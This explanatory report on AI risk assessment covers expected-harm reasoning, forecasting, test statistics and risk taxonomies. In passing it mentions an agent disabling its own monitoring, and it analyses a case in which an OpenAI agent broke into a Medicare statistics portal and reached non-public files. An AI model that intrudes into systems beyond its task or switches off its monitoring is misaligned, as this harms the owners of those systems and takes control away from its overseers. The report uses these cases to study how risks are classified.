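The ranking depends most on the chance of the extreme harm, which is also the number the assessor knows least about. The ranking changes when that chance reaches 0.19%. The assessor can estimate ordinary harm from records of complaints and accidents, and even a large mistake there makes little difference. If A's ordinary harm were twice as high as the records suggested, its expected harm would rise by only 100 units. If the chance of the extreme harm were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, A's expected harm would rise by 1,000 units and it would become the riskier system.

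The size of the extreme harm is also uncertain, but it has a limit however capable AI becomes. An accident could kill at most the roughly eight billion people now alive, although people who also count the loss of future generations put the total far higher. Once a system can cause the worst possible outcome, greater capability can make that outcome more likely but not more severe. The fifth premise is therefore stronger as a claim about probability than about severity.

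### Whether any imagined catastrophe can dominate

Critics can object that this reasoning lets anyone win an argument by inventing a big enough disaster. If someone describes a harm of a quadrillion units and gives it a one-in-a-billion chance, the expected harm rises by a million units, far more than everything in the table. Someone else could invent an equally large disaster that only more AI would prevent, and the two would cancel out.

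Bostrom illustrated the general problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day in return. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But however unlikely Pascal considers the promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to make the exchange seem worthwhile.

The objection is a good reason not to rank risks by expected harm alone when the probabilities are tiny and nobody can test them. It is much weaker when the probability is 0.1% or 1%. Householders routinely and reasonably insure against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening in a given year. Leaving the extreme harm out of the calculation amounts to setting its probability at zero. For a system whose limits nobody knows, that is the kind of strong assumption the Asilomar principle warns against.

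An assessor can also require a scenario to have steps that evidence could support or undermine. Suppose system A causes the extreme harm only if it can break into well-defended networks, someone uses it against essential services, and the operators fail to contain the damage. If the assessor gives each step a 10% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the whole scenario has a 0.1% chance. If tests then show for certain that the system can break into such networks, the probability rises to 1% and the expected harm rises from 1,100 to 10,100 units. If the system instead fails even with the best tools and plenty of computing time, the assessor has reason to lower the estimate. Pascal cannot test the mugger's promise in this way before handing over his wallet.

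Breaking a scenario into steps makes the estimate easier to question but doesn't make it reliable. An assessor who gave each step a 5% chance would calculate an expected harm of 225 units from system A, while one who gave each step 20% would calculate 8,100. The two assessors would rank A and B in opposite orders, even though they agreed on what the extreme harm was and how it would happen.

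## Estimating the probability of harms without precedent

An assessor who gives each step of a catastrophe a 10% chance needs a reason for choosing 10%. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes. Nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted epidemics or of AI systems escaping human control, so people disagree about whether such events can have meaningful probabilities.

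### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people know the odds or can work them out from records, and "uncertainty" for cases where they can't. His meaning of "uncertainty" is narrower than the Society for Risk Analysis's, which covers any lack of knowledge. Later writers added "ignorance" for cases where people don't even know what could happen.

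Suppose someone is about to draw something from a jar. If the jar holds 99 white balls and one red one, the chance of drawing red is 1%. If it holds red and white balls in unknown proportions, the person faces uncertainty in Knight's sense. If nobody knows what is in the jar, which might even contain a wasp, the person faces ignorance.

AI presents all of these problems. A bank can count how often its fraud filter blocks honest customers. People can describe an AI-assisted attack on a power grid but have no record for calculating its odds. There may also be harms nobody has thought of, which Kaplan and Garrick would put in their "other" category.

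Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, reply that people can always assign a probability. If someone would pay at most €1 for a ticket that pays €100 if the ball is red, they are acting as though the chance of red were 1%, whatever they know about the jar. Similarly, a developer who releases a model is acting as though its risk were low enough to accept.

We can assign a probability to a harm without precedent, but the number may carry very little information. Suppose an insurer has recorded 1,000 accidents in 100,000 trips, while an analyst has only a hunch about a new kind of vehicle. Both put the chance of an accident on the next trip at 1%. If an accident then happens, the insurer's estimate stays at about 1%. If the analyst gives the hunch the same weight as one past trip, the analyst's estimate jumps to about 50%. Anyone who acts on the analyst's 1% should be ready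 to abandon it quickly.

### Forecasts of human extinction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can normally justify a probability with records of similar events, a reliable theory or a good record of past forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters have none of these for AI.

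Estimates of asteroid risk rest on better evidence than estimates of AI risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. For AI risk, people have suggested extrapolating from the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor object that neither comparison is evidence about whether developers can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

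In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and specialist forecasters, called "superforecasters", tried to persuade each other. The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | A quarter of the group gave this or less | Median | A quarter of the group gave this or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
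| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The higher estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the lower ones from superforecasters, and few people changed their minds. They disagreed about how likely extinction was, not about what it would mean for humanity to die out.

Common scoring methods barely penalise forecasters who overestimate very rare events, so a good record of forecasting elections or wars doesn't show whose estimate of an unprecedented harm is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same figures but says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show with confidence that the first forecaster was better.

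They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it. They acknowledge reasons the estimates could be too low, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom. That argument is about who should have to justify a policy, and it doesn't show that the risk is low.

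Hickman (2024), in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer words such as "negligible". Numbers also make it easier to see how news changes opinions. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where Hickman worked, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before Russia invaded.

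This example supports forecasts of wars better than forecasts of extinction, because people forecasting the invasion could watch troops gather at the border and learned the answer within weeks. Hickman's argument works better for events that might come before a catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it at one in a million can each estimate the probability that an AI-assisted cyberattack will black out the United States for a day, and say how much such an attack would change their extinction estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, because people can check them.

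### What a clean test record shows

Testing can provide evidence about harms that occur in a single run of a model. Suppose a model completes *n* test runs without a failure, and each run independently has the same chance *p* of failing. The chance of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, testers can rule out any value of *p* that would make the record less than 5% likely. The limit is therefore:

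(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Clean test runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows at a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 every 1,000 days |

These figures are upper limits on the failure rate, not estimates of it. After 10,000 clean runs, the true rate could be zero or high enough to cause 300 failures a day, and the tests can't show which. The upper limit holds only if the test runs resemble real use and testers recognise every failure. An update that changes the model restarts the count of clean runs.

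The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets a demanding standard for aircraft. It says that any failure condition that could be catastrophic should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that total, or about one in a billion per flight hour.

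To show by testing alone that a failure occurs no more than once in a billion flight hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without that failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to log those hours.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. They considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If testers ran 10,000 copies of it continuously, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also found that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest".

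Fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose chance of failing on a given input was 98% after one fix and less than 0.1% after six. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority answer. If three versions failed independently, each once in a million runs, at least two would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 separately written versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A developer who uses one AI model to check another has the same problem if both make the same mistakes.

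AI developers have an advantage over people testing flight software because they can run many copies of a model cheaply. At a million test runs a day, they would complete three billion in about eight years. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run it much faster than real time. But someone has to judge every answer, and a harm that builds up over months or depends on millions of users won't appear in a single run.

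### Known parts and trained networks

Before selling an aircraft, manufacturers analyse its parts and the ways each can fail, rather than flying it for three billion hours. Suppose an aircraft loses its steering only if two pumps fail in the same hour, and each pump has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10 billion. To support the figure for one pump, engineers would need about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which would take about four months with 100 pumps running at once.

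The FAA does not rely on this arithmetic alone. As a rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and manufacturers must look for shared causes of failure, such as a fire that could destroy both pumps. For complex software-based systems, the FAA also uses "development assurance", a disciplined process of checking requirements, designs and finished products. This makes the regulator more confident that engineers have found and corrected errors, but it doesn't measure how often the software will fail.

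Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and transmission lines. A trained neural network is harder to analyse this way because, as Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, it doesn't divide neatly into such parts. It may also fail in new ways, such as by meeting its objective through a method its designers never anticipated.

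"Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI" adapts a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace how failures could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each route is. Assessors examine an AI system's abilities, its knowledge and the actions open to it, then trace how these could lead to harm in society. They record their evidence and assumptions, and combine their findings in a report card.

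Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands, such as "between 0.1% and 1%", for harms with little or no historical data. If an assessor puts the chance of an accident in that band and the damage between €10 million and €100 million, the expected loss is between €10,000 and €1 million. This wide range fairly reflects how little the assessor knows. But the true figure could lie outside it, because the assessor must choose the bands by judgement.

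### An estimate from expert judgement

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated how much AI adds to the cost of cybercrime. They built nine scenarios, ranging from simple phishing to espionage by the most capable states, and calculated the expected yearly loss from each:

Expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

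The researchers based the figures without AI on crime data, case studies and expert review. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular problems from two hacking benchmarks.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine considered only one scenario, in which criminals attack small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two extremes. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), this four-part format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

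This scenario required about 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 increased the expected loss. The estimate fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but the method also contributed to the fall. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those in the original data, leaving out some of the very large losses that had raised the average.

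In the ransomware scenario, where human and simulated experts could be compared directly, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times higher. The humans also disagreed among themselves much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that an attack would succeed. One expert gave a figure only a third as high as the baseline for a world without AI, perhaps because they overlooked the baseline.

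Small disagreements about the four factors also multiply into a large disagreement about the total loss. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, but argue that publishing them lets experts see where they disagree. For example, a company that learns experts disagree mostly about the number of attackers knows what to investigate next.

Ransomware should be one of the easier risks to estimate, since it already has many victims. But attackers rarely reveal their failures, and companies often hide attacks to protect their reputations. The model also leaves out improvements in defence and kinds of attack nobody has seen before.

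The probability of a biological attack is harder to estimate because so few have happened, and those few differ widely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the numbers in models of such attacks as "structured expert priors", meaning organised judgements made before any data could confirm them. Questioning experts carefully can make these judgements more precise, but nobody can check them against attacks that have never happened.

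Experts also need a common scale for harm, which even perfect forecasts would not provide. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the probabilities of different levels of severity over five years. It acknowledges that comparing different kinds of harm requires difficult judgements, such as how many deaths would be as bad as systematic voter suppression.

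### Why incident databases cannot supply the odds

One alternative to expert judgement is to count past harms. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers a simple insurance model in which harmful events occur at random and each causes a loss of random size. To use it, an insurer needs to know how often the events happen and how large the losses tend to be.

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor contain many real cases. But reporting is voluntary and the collections don't work together, as Ziosi and colleagues note. Developers also publish little about how much people use their systems. Analysts therefore don't know how many incidents happened or how many opportunities there were for one.

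An invented example shows how misleading a count can be.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 200 | 400 |
| Share of incidents that people report | 5% | 20% |
| Actual incidents | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Uses of AI | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Incidents per million uses | 4 | 1 |

Reports doubled while the true rate fell by three quarters. Someone with access only to the first row would reach the opposite conclusion.

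Compulsory reporting and better usage data could largely fix this problem for common harms, but not for unprecedented ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers estimating the chance of extinction from the number of deaths AI has caused so far. There are too few deaths to establish a trend, and the estimate would probably be extremely low. It would also be based on today's AI, whereas people who worry about extinction mostly worry about future systems.

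Incident reports are still valuable for showing that something can happen. One well-documented case of an agent disabling its own monitoring is enough to justify including that event in a list of scenarios, though it provides little evidence of how often the event will occur.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

People can sometimes agree on what to do about a harm without agreeing on how likely it is. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps routes from a hazard to a catastrophe without assigning probabilities to them. One route starts with a model that can help make biological weapons, leads to the release of a biological agent, and ends in mass deaths. Because this route involves deliberate misuse, a developer could try to block it by checking customers' identities and protecting the model from theft. Without probabilities,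 however, the map doesn't show how much to spend on these measures.

Aviation regulators also sometimes manage without probabilities. The FAA says emergency evacuations happen in too many different circumstances for anyone to determine the probabilities involved. It therefore requires particular design features or reliability tests for some evacuation equipment. A regulator could similarly require an AI agent to get a person's approval before making large payments. Such rules work best when people already understand which features help, as they do with emergency exits.

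Robust decision making, developed at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, is a method for finding actions that work reasonably well across a wide range of assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that suit many estimates of AI risk and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented below their essay that policies should also help if the risk is high.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model that might cause €1 billion of harm. A limited release with monitoring would cost €5 million and prevent 80% of the expected harm. Withholding the model would prevent all of it but lose €40 million in benefits. The table gives the expected cost of each choice in millions of euros.

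| Chance of the harm under full release | Full release | Limited release | Withhold the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5.2 | 40 |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 40 |
| 10% | 100 | 25 | 40 |

Across these probabilities, a limited release is at most €4.2 million worse than the best choice, while full release could be €75 million worse and withholding the model €39 million worse. A developer who wants to minimize this maximum regret would choose the limited release, even if its advisers' probability estimates differed by a factor of 100.

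The result depends heavily on the other assumptions. If the harm would cost €100 billion and had a 10% chance of occurring, the limited release would have an expected cost of about €2 billion, compared with €40 million for withholding the model. People who disagree about the severity of the harm could therefore still disagree about what to do. They could also dispute the 80% figure, or whether to consider probabilities above 10%.

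Whatever probabilities it uses, the table cannot include a harm that nobody has imagined. A developer can partly prepare for such harms by keeping its decisions reversible. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers if something unexpected goes wrong, but it cannot recall published weights. Reversibility helps if someone notices the problem before it has done most of its damage.

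## Sorting AI risks by cause and by kind of harm

Even without knowing how likely a harm is, a developer can name it, group it with similar harms and decide whose job it is to prevent it. Researchers, companies and governments have published dozens of taxonomies of AI risk for this purpose. Some sort risks by cause, others by the kind of harm or by who is responsible.

Howard and Longstaff's tests for classifications of computer attacks also apply to these schemes. Categories should cover every case without overlapping, and different people should put the same case in the same category. General-purpose AI makes these tests hard to meet. If nobody can list all of a system's uses, nobody can check that the categories cover them, and if an agent chooses its own actions, people may disagree about what caused the harm.

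### Building the MIT AI Risk Repository

In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) combined 74 of these taxonomies in a public database maintained by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. In April 2024 they searched an academic database and seven preprint servers for documents proposing a general classification of AI risks. This search, along with citation checks and expert suggestions, produced 17,288 articles.

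Two researchers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their choices and showed them the articles most likely to be relevant first. They stopped after 7,945 articles, when they were unlikely to find anything else relevant. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025 they had considered another 122 recommended documents, and 31 of those qualified.

The team had chosen four papers it knew were relevant, and the software ranked one of them several thousand places down the queue. The researchers could spot this mistake because they already knew the paper existed. After they switched to a different model, the paper appeared within the first two results.

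The team then copied every category and subcategory of risk from the frameworks, which gave 1,725 entries. The same risk can appear many times. Unfair discrimination, for example, appears in 63% of the frameworks, each of which adds at least one entry. The total therefore measures how much people have written about AI risk, and the number of different risks must be much smaller.

Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries in two ways, by cause and by domain of harm. Each time, they started with an existing taxonomy and changed its categories when entries did not fit.

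### Entity, intent and timing

The causal taxonomy grew out of eight "pathways" to dangerous AI that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy described in 2016. Each pathway pairs when an AI becomes dangerous (before or after deployment) with why (on purpose, by mistake, because of its environment, or independently). The MIT coders found "cause" too broad and replaced it with "actor". They later changed "actor" to "entity" after an expert pointed out that a gun can be involved in a killing without being an actor.

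The final version has three questions, each with three possible answers. The shares come from the supplement where Slattery and colleagues report their coding.

| Question | Answer | Meaning | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A person's decision or action causes the risk | 38% |
| | AI | An AI system's decision or action causes it | 42% |
| | Other | People and AI cause it together, or the source is unclear | 20% |
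| Intent | Intentional | It is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Unintentional | It is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Other | The source does not make the intent clear | 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | It occurs before deployment | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | It occurs after deployment | 62% |
| | Other | It occurs in both periods, or the source is unclear | 25% |

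The coders could apply these questions to 1,480 of the 1,725 entries. Most of the others were too vague or did not describe a risk. The most common combination, at 18%, was a person causing harm intentionally after deployment, such as a fraudster using a chatbot to write scam messages. The next most common, at 14%, was an AI causing harm unintentionally after deployment.

The entity question accounts for autonomy by separating what an AI does from what a person does, but it leaves open who is to blame, so the responsibility gap remains. The timing question works less well for systems that change after release. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that developers now deploy, monitor and retrain models in continuous cycles. For example, a coding assistant that learns from its users every few hours is in development and in use at the same time.

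### Seven domains and 24 subdomains

The MIT team started its domain taxonomy from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, which Weidinger and colleagues published in 2022. That paper sorted risks into six areas, none of which fit failures of AI systems, attacks on them, or competition between developers well. The team filled these gaps, partly by adding a seventh domain.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks | Share of frameworks |
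|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared sense of reality | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and targeted manipulation | 16% | 73% |
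| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals against human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 26% | 78% |

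Sorting AI risks by kind of harm makes it less of a problem that people cannot foresee every use of a system. A chatbot might mislead a patient about a drug or an investor about a company, and both cases fall under false or misleading information, a category people can create without anticipating either one. But the category is too broad to help a developer choose which drug questions to test.

The taxonomy also covers abilities that nobody has seen yet, because its "Dangerous capabilities" category has no upper limit. The category includes everything from skilled persuasion to an AI copying itself onto other computers. However, the Repository does not record how likely or severe any risk is, so it does little to resolve the problem of unknown capability.

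Several subdomains describe conditions that can lead to harm rather than harms themselves. Lack of transparency can stop people from noticing or correcting an error, and competitive dynamics might lead a company to release an unsafe model. One chain of events can therefore involve several subdomains, as when two companies race, one releases a model too early, and criminals use it in a cyberattack. Slattery and colleagues accept that the domains overlap, but their coders put each entry in the single most relevant domain.

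### Misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a much shorter scheme, dividing the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories with eight headings in total.

| Category | Headings |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
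| Malfunctions | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy |

These categories are easy to remember, and each roughly matches a different remedy. A company can look for criminals among its customers, test its model for errors, or study what happens when millions of people use it. But one event can fit more than one category. If a criminal tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, the event is both misuse and a malfunction. If people stop checking a model's unreliable medical advice, the harm comes from both the model's errors and their dependence on it.

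The scheme also leaves out some well-known risks. The report concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. According to a footnote, its scope is narrower than that of the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. A hiring program that rejects qualified women would clearly have fallen within the scope of the 2025 report, but the 2026 report has no separate heading for it. The risk still exists, but the 2026 report leaves it to other assessments, such as the work of a United Nations panel.

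### Completeness through accountability

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) tried to cover every society-wide AI risk by sorting the risks according to who is accountable. Chin lists their six types: responsibility is too diffuse to assign to anyone, the AI's effects are bigger than its makers expected, the effects are worse than they expected, the makers are willfully indifferent to the harm, criminals use the AI as a weapon, or states use it as a weapon.

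A series of questions leads to roughly these types:

1. Is there an identifiable group behind the AI? If not, responsibility is diffuse.
2. If there is, did the group expect the AI to have a large effect on society? If not, the effect was bigger than expected.
3. If it did, did it also expect the harm? If not, the effect was worse than expected.
4. If it expected the harm, did it want it? If not, it was willfully indifferent.
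5. If it wanted the harm, was it a state or a criminal group?

Almost any harm has a place in this sequence, even one that nobody has thought of yet. An AI with unforeseen abilities still has makers, and they either expected its effects or did not. This gives Critch and Russell a good answer to the objection that nobody can list every use or predict every ability.

This kind of completeness is easy to achieve, though, since dividing harms into those that happen on weekdays and those that happen at weekends would also cover everything. The six types are more useful because they help identify whom to regulate, but they don't help predict which accidents to expect. When the MIT team coded the risks in *TASRA*, they found only four of the 24 subdomains.

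The questions can also be hard to answer. Suppose one company publishes a model, a second trains it further, and a hospital connects it to patient records. An investigator could treat the three as one group or decide that nobody is responsible. Employees of the same company may also give different answers about what it "expected."

### Describing a risk on seven dimensions

Chin describes each risk on seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a single category. Psychiatrists have made a similar change in diagnosis, where fixed categories did not capture the complexity of real patients.

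| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional, or unintentional |
| Competency | The AI succeeds at something unwanted, or fails at something wanted |
| Entity | Humans, AI, or a combination |
| Polarity | A single agent, or several that interact |
| Linearity | A direct chain of events, or one with feedback and cascades |
| Reach | The harm stays mostly with those involved, or spills over to others |
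| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect |

These values allow 192 combinations, compared with 27 in the MIT causal taxonomy. Chin links many of the values to safeguards. For example, if several agents interact, a developer can map the connections between them. If small failures could cascade, engineers can use methods that examine the whole system. An assessor can so begin to choose safeguards for a new risk before anyone has named it.

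The scheme has no dimension for timing, so it does not show whether a risk arises before release or through later changes. Its ratings also depend on judgement. Chin reasonably describes the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear and first-order. But Chin also rates its reach as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mainly on those directly involved. Another assessor could reasonably choose the opposite rating, because people killed by a nerve agent on a train had no part in making or releasing it.

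### One breach under three schemes

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was doing a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). The agent reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI found the breach in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs, and told the government in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

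The table shows one reasonable classification under each scheme, and what might change it.

| Scheme | Likely classification | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| MIT: entity | AI | "Other", if OpenAI's decision to give the agent internet access mattered as much |
| MIT: intent | Intentional | "Unintentional", if OpenAI's goals count and the agent's do not |
| MIT: timing | Pre-deployment | "Post-deployment", if outside customers were already using the agent |
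| MIT: domain | AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | Loss of privacy, or dangerous capabilities |
| International AI Safety Report | Malfunction | Malicious use, if every cyberattack belongs there |
| TASRA | Bigger or worse than expected | Willful indifference, if OpenAI foresaw such a breach and carried on |

The timing is the most surprising answer, because the MIT team defines "deployment" as use by end users and not just by developers. An evaluation run would be pre-deployment, even though the server belonged to a real government. Less than 2% of the coded entries are risks that an AI causes intentionally before deployment. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to released products could hide threats from development itself, and the Medicare breach is a good example of such a threat.

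Different schemes define "intent" differently. For the MIT team, an outcome is intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal. The break-in was intentional in this sense if the agent entered the server to get data for its task, whether or not the agent has a mind. The coders marked 52% of entries about AI pursuing its own goals as intentional. Chin uses intent to separate misuse from accidents, so the same breach would be unintentional. A reader comparing figures from the two schemes could easily mistake this difference in definition for a disagreement about the evidence.

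The International AI Safety Report lists cyberattacks under malicious use. Nobody seems to have wanted to harm Medicare, so the breach fits better under malfunctions, though "malfunction" is an odd word for a successful break-in. Chin's competency dimension describes the breach better, because the AI succeeded at something unwanted.

*TASRA* deals with harm to whole societies, so an incident at one statistics portal is very small by its standards. Even if the same thing happened to a national power grid, choosing between *TASRA*'s types of risk would depend on what OpenAI had expected, which outsiders might not know.

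These classifications differ because the schemes sort by different things. Two assessors who agreed on the definition of deployment and on whose goals count could fill in most of the table the same way. The choice of classification could still affect policy. A regulator who filed the breach under malicious use might require stricter checks on customers, which would not have stopped an agent in OpenAI's own evaluation. One who filed it under pre-deployment would look at how companies contain their agents during tests.

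### How often the answer is "other"

In the MIT causal taxonomy, "other" accounts for 20% of answers about entity, 30% about intent and 25% about timing. These "other" answers often belong to different risks. Adding up the published combinations suggests that only about half of the coded risks have a definite answer to all three questions.

Some causes are mixed. Generative models use large amounts of electricity in both training and everyday use, so assigning this risk to only one of those stages would be wrong. Other entries are vague. One mentions that external tools "present trustworthiness and privacy issues" without making clear whether anyone intends the harm. The coders recorded what each document said and did not guess what its authors meant. Clearer writing would reduce the number of vague entries but not the number with mixed causes.

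The share of "other" answers varies greatly between kinds of harm.

| Subdomain | "Other" for entity | "Other" for intent | "Other" for timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 13% | 17% | 6% |
| False or misleading information | 9% | 32% | 21% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 18% | 34% | 48% |
| Competitive dynamics | 25% | 15% | 55% |
| Loss of human agency | 50% | 48% | 33% |

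The causal taxonomy works best for harms that resemble crimes such as fraud, which usually has a culprit, a purpose and a date. It is harder to apply to loss of human agency, which can happen gradually as people accept a system's repeated offers to make more of their decisions. No single act causes that loss, so there is no good answer to the question of whose act it was.

Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use training requirements for risks from human decisions and technical standards for the 42% from AI systems. But these percentages count entries, so they don't show which causes are most dangerous or do the most harm. If ten more frameworks mentioned biased algorithms, the share of risks from AI would go up without anyone being in more danger.

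### What an average framework leaves out

The average framework in the Repository covers eight of the 24 subdomains. Individual frameworks cover between one and 20. A company that based its risk assessment on a typical framework would miss two-thirds of the subdomains.

A reader of several frameworks can still miss some risks, because the frameworks tend to repeat the same popular topics. Only five of the 72 frameworks with usable entries mention multi-agent risks, and only two mention AI welfare. Someone who read ten of the 72 at random would have a 46% chance of missing multi-agent risks.

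Low coverage can be deliberate. One framework covers a single subdomain because it is about harm to animals, and Chin's covers five because it is about catastrophes. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered 11. Coverage is also measured against the MIT list, which the researchers built from these same frameworks, so a risk missing from all 74 would not lower any framework's score.

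### Whether two coders would agree

Nobody knows whether different people using the MIT taxonomies would sort the same risk the same way. A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where relevant. Slattery and colleagues say they have not formally studied whether outside users can reliably sort new risks with their categories.

Their paper reports that two researchers agreed on whether to include 21 of 23 articles (91%) in the collection, but choosing articles is a different task from deciding whether a risk is intentional.

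A proper test would have to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two coders ignored the entries and answered the timing question at random, using the overall shares of 13%, 62% and 25%. They would still agree 46% of the time:

0.13² + 0.62² + 0.25² ≈ 0.46

Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

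If two coders agreed on timing for 80% of entries, kappa would be about 0.63, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A matching full classification also requires agreement on the other two questions. If the coders agreed 90% of the time on each of the three questions, and disagreements on one were independent of disagreements on the others, their full classifications would match only 73% of the time.

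The "other" option could make coders seem to agree more than they do. If one coder chose it because a person and an AI both contributed to the harm, and another chose it because the source was unclear, the database would record a match.

Software can apply the categories more consistently, and the AI Incident Database uses automatic classifications of its incidents under the MIT taxonomy. But consistent classifications can still be wrong, because a program could misapply "intentional" the same way every time.

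### The twenty-fourth subdomain

The first version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) listed 23 subdomains of risk. The newest subdomain, added later, is multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other.

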